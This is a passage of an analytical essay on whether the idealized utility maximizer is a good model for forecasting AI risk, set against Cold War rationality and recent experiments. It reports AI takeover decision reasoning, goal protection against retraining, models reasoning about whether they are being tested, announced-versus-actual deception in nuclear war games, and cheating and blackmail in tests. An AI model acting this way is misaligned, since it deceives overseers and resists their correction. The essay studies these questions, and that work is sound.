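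The scope of the goal matters too. As Bales notes, an agent that gets one unit of utility for each chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many, always has a use for more resources. An agent that wants to win this afternoon's game has much less use for them. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that many unintended motives could be similarly modest. For example, if an AI mainly wants a high score from a grader, developers can give it one.

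Yudkowsky and Soares expect any complicated mixture of preferences to include at least one that is open-ended. If an AI has 20 independent preferences, each with a 10% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Carlsmith doubts that AI must have so many different preferences. He also points out that having some reason to take over the world is different from deciding to do it.

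His framework for that decision includes how satisfied the AI is with its safe options, how much it wants the power, how much it fears failure, and how averse it is to the methods. He gives no formula, but a simple one shows how the parts interact. Let p be the chance that a takeover succeeds, G the gain from success over the best safe option, L the loss from failure, and I the AI's aversion to the act itself. The AI attempts it if

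$$pG > (1-p)L + I$$

With G = 2, L = 10 and I = 1, the AI attempts a takeover only if p is above 11/12, or about 92%. If I is 3 instead, it never makes the attempt, even when success is certain. But if success is certain and I is zero, any gain is enough. Carlsmith thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume something like this last case.

A very capable AI would come closer to that case, because it would be more likely to succeed and would have more methods available. An AI that hates lying might find a way to take over without telling a lie, so its aversion wouldn't stop it. People who work on AI safety call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, and Carlsmith regards it as serious. An absolute prohibition has its own problem, because an AI that gives infinite weight to not lying may become obsessed with avoiding the slightest chance of saying something false.

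### Will training give it the intended goals?

This is another prediction, and it doesn't depend on the AI being a maximizer, because developers can fail to produce the motives they want in any sort of mind. But the step from imperfect motives to catastrophe often relies on a limiting case. The argument is that if a superintelligence optimizes as hard as possible for slightly wrong values, the result will be worth almost nothing to people.

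Carlsmith accepts this for an AI that pursues long-term goals without restraint. In *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025), he summarizes the book's argument even more briefly: AI will have weird, alien motives, so doom follows. He thinks this leaves out a step. An unrestrained AI would be safe only if its values were exactly right, but developers don't have to build an AI that they would trust to run the universe. They could aim for one that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize control. Even perfect values wouldn't guarantee that refusal, because an AI that wanted exactly what we want might take over to bring it about.

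Refusing such opportunities allows more room for error. Image classifiers identify cats in some inhuman way, and carefully altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool them, but they still recognize most new pictures of cats. Carlsmith imagines an AI motivated by "schmonesty," a concept that matches honesty throughout training but diverges from it in certain other cases. The harm depends on which cases those are. An odd answer to a question about a riddle would do little harm, but if schmonesty permits lying whenever a lie would help the AI escape, the result could be a disaster.

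He also doubts MIRI's comparison with evolution. Natural selection couldn't have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept. But a language model learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness early in training, before developers try to shape its motives.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the dangerous cases are the ones training can't cover, because developers can't safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world to see what it does. An AI may also behave well in training in order to mislead them. Carlsmith, who wrote his essay shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, concedes much of this. He thinks that relying on smarter-than-human AI with alien motives to turn down power "seems extremely dangerous," and he shares their alarm that anyone might have to try it. But he doesn't think failure is nearly certain, because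 "not exactly right" covers a wide range of motives and only some of them lead to catastrophe.

### From model to forecast

Some writers on AI risk do move from an idealization to a forecast without the evidence the forecast needs. Thornley collected passages claiming that theorems support the maximizer model. One passage, whose writer may not hold the view it describes, summarizes the argument as "'no Dutch booking' implies 'VNM axioms' implies 'AI risk.'" (To be Dutch-booked is to accept bets that guarantee a loss.) The step to the axioms has the gaps that Thornley and Bales found, and the step to AI risk also needs a premise about what the AI wants.

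Yudkowsky did something similar in one sentence of a list of premises he once put to the economist Bryan Caplan. As Caplan reproduces it, the sentence begins with the claim that "an AI doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you," and the supporting example is a paperclip maximizer, which would use people for their atoms. The claim about AI in general is true, but the example shows only what one extreme sort of AI would do. Caplan agreed that AI wouldn't be automatically nice, which is all the general claim requires.

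Not everyone treats the idealized maximizer as a prediction. Bostrom argued for his two theses without the theorem, and Arbital lists several ways its own argument could fail. The case for a serious risk also doesn't depend on a perfect maximizer. A company can buy up its competitors and mislead its regulators even if its board prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Similarly, suppose an AI works toward some result over months, is consistent enough to carry out a plan, and understands that people might switch it off before it finishes. It may deceive them if its aversion to doing so is too weak, even without complete preferences, a utility function or any interest in the distant future.

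Confidence that catastrophe is the default is harder to defend if the agent isn't a perfect maximizer. A perfect maximizer will take any advantage, however small, and no scruple will stop it. With a less extreme agent, the outcome depends on how strong its scruples are, how likely it is to succeed and how broad its goals are, and the theorems don't determine any of these. Bales concludes that it may be more useful to study which goals an AI is likely to develop than to refine the formal model. He recommends using several models together and calls them "small islands of evidence in a vast sea of uncertainty."

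The choice of model also affects where people look for solutions. Carlsmith suspects that focusing on agents with a single, fixed utility function has hurt research on AI that accepts correction. Such an agent usually has some reason either to resist shutdown or to seek it. Thornley has since proposed training agents to have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, so that they wouldn't give up anything to influence the timing. Nobody has shown that this would work in a very capable system, and training might fail to produce or preserve such preferences. But the proposal depends on a preferential gap, so a researcher who assumed that every advanced agent must be a maximizer would have had no reason to consider it. This blind spot comes from the model itself, as the critics' argument requires.

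## What evidence could settle the question

One overlooked proposal about shutdown isn't enough to discredit a whole body of argument. The critics' charge combines several claims that different people could check. Historians could ask whether the model led RAND's analysts into error or whether the institution would have made the same errors without it. Anyone could count how often writers on AI risk use the maximizer as a forecast. Experimenters could test whether AI systems become more like maximizers as they become more capable, which must be true if the maximizer is a limiting case.

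### Models and institutions in the Cold War

To show that a model caused an error, a historian has to compare its users with people who worked on similar problems without it. RAND's two rival war games came close to such a comparison, but they differed in rules and players as well as in their use of formal reasoning.

Comparisons with other periods are less favorable to the critics, because people can evidently overrate a first strike or an enemy's arsenal without using game theory. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, recalls that leaders before the First World War believed railroads and fast-firing artillery favored the side that attacked first. This belief helped drive the rush to war in 1914, before game theory was developed, and it was wrong because the new technology favored the defense. The commentary also groups the missile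 gap with the false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war as examples of threats that officials exaggerated.

That doesn't rule out the model as a cause, since an error can have more than one. A better test would be to collect many Cold War estimates whose accuracy historians can now judge, and record who paid for each one and whether the analysts used a formal model. Suppose that studies funded by the Air Force exaggerated the Soviet threat 60% of the time and other studies 20% of the time, with or without a formal model. The sponsor would then be the more likely cause. If instead studies that used a formal model were wrong 60% of the time and the rest 20%, regardless of who paid, the model would be the more likely cause.

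The estimates would have to answer the same questions, because analysts turned to formal methods where there was little data, and everyone makes more mistakes when data is scarce. Historians would also need to look at the kind of error. The bomber study counted aircrew lives as zero because of a habit of leaving out what nobody could measure, so that error is better evidence against the method than the missile gap is.

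### What AI risk papers assume

One kind of evidence would be a count of how writers use the maximizer. The closest large review, *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), counted other things. The three reviewers searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024 for work on AI and existential risk. They found 233 items, removed 45 duplicates and discarded off-topic papers, which left 81. At least two reviewers read each paper. They recorded how it defined AI, how it handled time and probability, and which economic, material and political conditions it discussed.

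Almost none of the papers discussed those conditions. Most treated AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities keep growing, and did not address who owns it, who supplies its chips or who might regulate it. This supports the complaint that AI risk arguments leave out institutions and delays. Estimates of dates and probabilities were "very widespread," and one paper argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

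Another result fits less well with the charge that the utility-maximizer model was inherited from Cold War rationality. A considerable share of the papers linked dangerous AI to consciousness, sentience or something similar. One predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality." The maximizer needs no such awareness, and neither did the rational agents modeled at RAND. Giving a machine a fear of death makes it too human, which is the opposite of the usual complaint that utility functions make an agent not human enough.

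Bareis and colleagues didn't count how many papers rely on a maximizer, and they report most of their findings in phrases like "almost no contribution" instead of numbers. They reviewed only peer-reviewed articles, which leaves out most of what Yudkowsky and MIRI have written, although they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. They also aren't neutral, since they conclude that the futures in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than to anything policymakers should prioritize.

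A more useful count would include the books and blog posts. For each appearance of a maximizer, readers would note whether the writer meant it as an illustration, an idealization, a limiting case or a prediction. They would then check whether the conclusion still had any support without that passage. Many writers mention paperclips, but the charge of repeating Cold War mistakes applies only to those whose conclusions depend on the maximizer. MIRI's argument from training probably doesn't depend on it, whatever its other problems, but an argument that went directly from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to catastrophe would.

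In a late 2025 article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, the policy scholar Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech attributes the idea of artificial general intelligence to three fallacies: that machine intelligence can become limitlessly general, that machines have desires and a wish to survive, and that superior calculation brings unlimited physical power. Neuroscience News' *The AI Apocalypse Is Not a Real Existential Threat* describes one of his examples, a boat-racing video game in which an AI circled the course because that scored more points than winning the race. Mueller calls this a fault in the game's reward structure, which programmers can fix.

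Defenders of the optimizer model could also cite the same boat. Its designers wanted it to win but rewarded it for points, so it pursued points. Mueller is right that nobody needs to suppose the program had come alive, and that people can correct a boat in a video game. The disagreement is about whether people could still correct a system that understood what they were about to do.

### Consistent preferences

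The best evidence that AI systems are becoming more like utility maximizers comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders, because a model may change its answer when the question changes slightly.

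They then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers. In their method each event has an average utility, m, and a spread, s, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model prefers event 1 to event 2 is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, converts a difference in utility into a probability. If event 1 has an average utility of 1, event 2 has an average of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose event 1 about 76% of the time. If no set of utilities predicts the model's answers well, its preferences are incoherent.

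The fit improved with model size. Mazeika and colleagues also estimated how often preferences among three events ran in a circle, like the traveler's preferences among cities. Tossing a coin for each comparison would produce a circle a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, and they valued a situation more when it was likely to lead to a good result. When the models could answer freely, for example about which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest ones chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

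Rohin Shah's objection that any behavior maximizes some utility function has little force here, because the researchers fixed the list of events in advance and a circular ranking would have failed the test. The large models were mostly coherent.

GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference when asked directly. Larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, which resembles the goal protection Omohundro predicted. But larger models were also more strongly opposed to gaining power by force, which he would not have predicted.

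Thornley's main objection concerned completeness, which the experiment tests poorly. Mazeika and colleagues treat confident, stable answers as a sign of completeness, which is reasonable up to a point. But the test doesn't allow "neither." A model with no preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album still has to type "A" or "B," so its answers are a poor guide to whether it has preferential gaps.

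Another of their results seems to point away from coherence. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum later, and found that the larger models' answers fit a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. On such a curve, a sum A that arrives after a delay D is worth A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 0.25 per month. A model offered $1,000 now or $1,200 in a month takes the $1,000, because the later sum is worth only $960 to it. If both payments are delayed by a year, they are worth $250 and about $282, so it chooses the $1,200. Once the year has passed, it switches to the $1,000. Someone who knew this could charge it once to choose the later payment and again to switch back. Mazeika and colleagues correctly stress that such a curve gives weight to the distant future, but a perfectly coherent planner would not reverse its choice like this.

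The source of the consistency is also unclear. Larger models' utilities resemble each other, and the researchers suspect that this comes from overlapping training data. People have written a great deal about which events are better than others, and a model could reproduce that ranking without having the goal of bringing any of those events about. The free answers are some evidence that the ranking affects what models say, but saving a painting in an imaginary fire is very different from pursuing a goal for months.

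### Systematic and erratic failures

Longer tasks give a different picture. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different wrong things each time. They ran each question at least 30 times and divided the error in two:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that says 12 half the time and 16 the other half has the same squared bias, plus a variance of 4. What the researchers call error-incoherence is variance as a share of the total, so it is 0 for the first model and 4/20, or 20%, for the second. (Their multiple-choice experiments use a version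 of this for probabilities, but the idea is the same.)

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Longer reasoning might only reflect a harder question, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but much more erratic.

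The effect of size was less clear. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors. On the hardest ones, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of several sizes to imitate a simple optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Greater size reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. So a language model with an aim may still be bad at carrying it out over many steps.

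Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a bad goal consistently. If that's right, the perfect maximizer is a poor guide to how AI will fail. But their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, while a large one has 5 and 15. Error-incoherence rises from 40% to 75%, even though total error falls from 100 to 20 and variance falls by more than half.

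A model with one goal can also get very different results from one attempt to the next. A burglar who tries a new door every night and usually fails would look erratic by this measure. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the study switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning, and that Hägele and colleagues' blog post summarizing it is worse. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't determine the conclusion.

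The most important limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that their main tasks had correct answers and, they believe, training that rewarded roughly the right thing. The case for AI risk is about training that rewards the wrong thing, as in the boat race. The researchers worry that in such cases consistent error would come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the mistaken target more reliably. Their experiments are therefore evidence against one way a model could develop a consistent bad goal, but not against the way MIRI writes about most.

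Errors can also shrink when a system checks its work. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, as statistical theory predicts. An agent often can't undo an action and try again, but it can plan several times before it acts. A reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the essay behind the experiments, proposes asking how much influence a system has over its surroundings instead of how coherent it is. That is a better question about danger, but it leaves open whether the maximizer is a good model.

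The two studies are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues measured whether models rank outcomes consistently, and Hägele and colleagues measured whether they perform consistently. Many people know exactly what they want but pursue it badly. A maximizer needs both abilities, and so far there is better evidence that models are acquiring the first.

### Language models play at nuclear war

An experiment in February 2026 made the Cold War comparison fairly literal. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises totalling 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Payne adapted the 30 possible actions, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear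 war, from an escalation ladder that Herman Kahn published in 1965.

The models used nuclear weapons often. Claude escalated at least to tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full strategic war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a rule simulating accidents escalated its choice.

Payne also found deception. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight listed concessions, even when it was losing.

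The behavior of GPT-5.2 gives some support to the idea that machines which optimize end up reasoning like RAND, but it does not prove it. The model was restrained and lost every game against the other models when a scenario had no deadline, but when there was one, it won 75% of the time and used at least tactical nuclear weapons in every game. A maximizer that cared only about winning would also gamble if it were certain to lose at the deadline, because it would have nothing to lose by trying. But Payne built the deadlines into the scenarios, so the games that had them also differed in other ways.

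There is at least as much evidence that the models were drawing on their training data, which includes a great deal of writing about the Cold War. Gemini's output explicitly appealed to the "rationality of irrationality," an old idea in deterrence theory, and Claude's described its own side as a "declining hegemon." Payne had also based the two countries loosely on Cold War powers, taken the escalation ladder from Kahn, and separated words from actions partly to test Schelling's ideas. Models given this setup would probably produce something resembling Cold War behavior.

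The missing concessions fit either explanation. A maximizer would have conceded something if that improved its chances of winning, but conceding may never have helped, because every game produced a winner. When RAND's mathematicians designed a game that rewarded striking first, human players fought nuclear wars in it, so the rules may again be part of the cause. Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario.

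Researchers could test whether the models were optimizing or following a script by changing the words and the rewards independently. They could keep the scoring but turn the countries into rival shipping companies and the missiles into price cuts. If the models were still as aggressive, optimization would be the better explanation. They could also keep the missiles but change the scoring so that using them always lost the game. Models that launched anyway would be following a script. An earlier tournament that Payne describes offers some evidence for optimization, because Gemini was also ruthless in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no missiles in it. But the models' training data also includes writing about the prisoner's dilemma, so Gemini could have been following a script there too.

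Most of the published criticism doesn't address why the models in Payne's games played as they did. AI Frontiers objects that no government would let an AI decide on a nuclear launch. American law calls for a human in the decision, the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that AI should never have this authority, and political leaders don't like giving up power. In a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none involved nuclear decisions. This is a good reason not to treat the games as a forecast of war.

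The commentary also repeats the misleading claim that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time. In Payne's results, 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats. The models fired nuclear weapons less often.

### Training, and models that suspect a test

Evidence about how training forms goals bears more directly on catastrophe than any war game. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehavior to about zero in a test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself, which is a quite different task. Training it directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits. So developers can instill good behavior that carries over to new situations,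 but a high test score doesn't always show that they have.

Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI systems for deception, reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions during training would affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, and Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad ones. Omohundro expected a capable agent to protect its goals, and GLM-5.3 did something similar, though only occasionally and apparently on behalf of its developers.

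All such evidence is weaker if the models know that researchers are watching. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't mean the model faked good behavior, but it makes its good behavior harder to interpret.

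Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous goals. A model with good goals passes their test 99% of the time, and one with dangerous goals passes 40% of the time if it doesn't recognize the test. After a pass, the chance of dangerous goals falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.99} \approx 4.3\%$$

If the dangerous model recognizes the test and therefore passes 98% of the time, the same calculation gives 9.9%, so the researchers learn almost nothing from the test.

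Bad behavior also becomes harder to interpret. A model that thinks a situation is fictional may behave badly because the story seems to call for a villain. Nothing in Payne's games suggests that the models believed they were firing real missiles. People behave differently in games too, but researchers can place copies of an AI in a thousand versions of the same situation and vary how realistic each one looks, which they usually can't do with a human player. If the AI's behavior stays the same whether or not it seems to suspect a test, the results deserve more trust.

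### Can anyone prove the pessimists wrong?

Barnett and colleagues see a deeper problem in the case for doom than weak experiments. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable," because it makes predictions about superintelligent AI but none that anyone could test on earlier systems. They want some evidence for the theory, though they don't require anyone to produce a hostile superintelligence first. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares neither foresaw language models nor predicted that such capable ones would be so easy to make friendly, yet have found their theory compatible with whatever happened.

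One analogy in this debate is a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, and one could argue that most possible motives for sharing food are not generous. But without specific evidence of a plot, nobody should believe in it. Millions of people use AI every day, in situations that training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it planning to kill everyone.

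The comparison works well for today's systems, but it relies on how much we already know about coworkers, who share our biology and mostly want to keep their jobs. It would be less convincing if the coworker had started last week, behaved noticeably better when the boss was in the room, and could not use the poison until next year. S.K.'s point-by-point reply to the essay raises similar objections. Leading models can probably detect when people are testing them, and none could yet survive without people or take over. A model that understood this would have little reason to try either, whatever its goals.

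Another reader defended the argument more generally, saying that some dangers may not appear until models are very capable, so the case for them has to be logical and can't be answered by pointing to a lack of empirical evidence. This is partly right, because an argument can show without data that a danger is possible, and that is enough to justify looking into it. But logic alone can't show that extinction is the default outcome, because the premises about training, goals and ability are empirical claims.

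The reply is also open to Collier's objection that Yudkowsky and Soares still use current AI as evidence of danger. They list six kinds of misbehavior by current systems as signs of "alien drives," including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks, and a period when the chatbot Grok praised Hitler.

Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are human failings, since Hitler was a person. But this reply risks making their theory unfalsifiable, because models learn from human writing and almost anything a model does will have some human precedent. S.K. offers GPT-4o's obsession with spirals as a counterexample, and adds that human drives in a model would be little comfort, given what people have done to each other.

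Barnett and colleagues' best argument is that training an AI is more like raising a child than like evolution. Natural selection could influence behavior only through genes, which hold far less information than a brain and none of what an animal learns during its life, while training directly adjusts every connection in an artificial network. They think a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will predictably condemn it too. S.K. replies that cultures have condemned sex outside marriage just as firmly, with less success. Experiments can address this disagreement, at least, and Kutasov and colleagues have started running them.

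The forecast of extinction is hard to test safely, but several steps of the argument for it are not. If capable AI tends toward coherence, circular preferences should keep disappearing as models improve, including over long tasks. If training reliably misses its target, good behavior should fail to carry over to unfamiliar situations, and more often as models become more capable. Pessimists could answer most of the complaint that their forecast can be kept whatever the evidence by saying in advance which results would lower their estimate, and by how much. Optimists could do the same, since they can also keep saying "we will notice problems and fix them" after many failures.

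The table lists some results that would matter to the dispute over the model. That dispute is narrower than the question of whether AI is dangerous.

| Finding | Whom it would favor |
|---|---|
| On the same questions, Cold War studies that used formal models went wrong more often than studies that didn't, whoever paid for them | Critics |
| Cold War errors followed the sponsor's interests, with or without a formal model | Defenders |
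| Most arguments for AI risk lose their support when the maximizer is crossed out | Critics |
| More capable models pursue the same unintended goal through long, unfamiliar tasks, with no sign that they suspect a test | Defenders |
| More capable models remain erratic on long tasks, even when they can check their work and training rewarded the wrong thing | Critics |
| AI causes a disaster through a string of unrelated mistakes | Critics of the model, but not people who think AI is safe |
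| Models behave well in tests that they recognize | Neither |
| Models fire nuclear weapons in a game based on Cold War strategy | Neither, until someone changes the words and the scoring separately |
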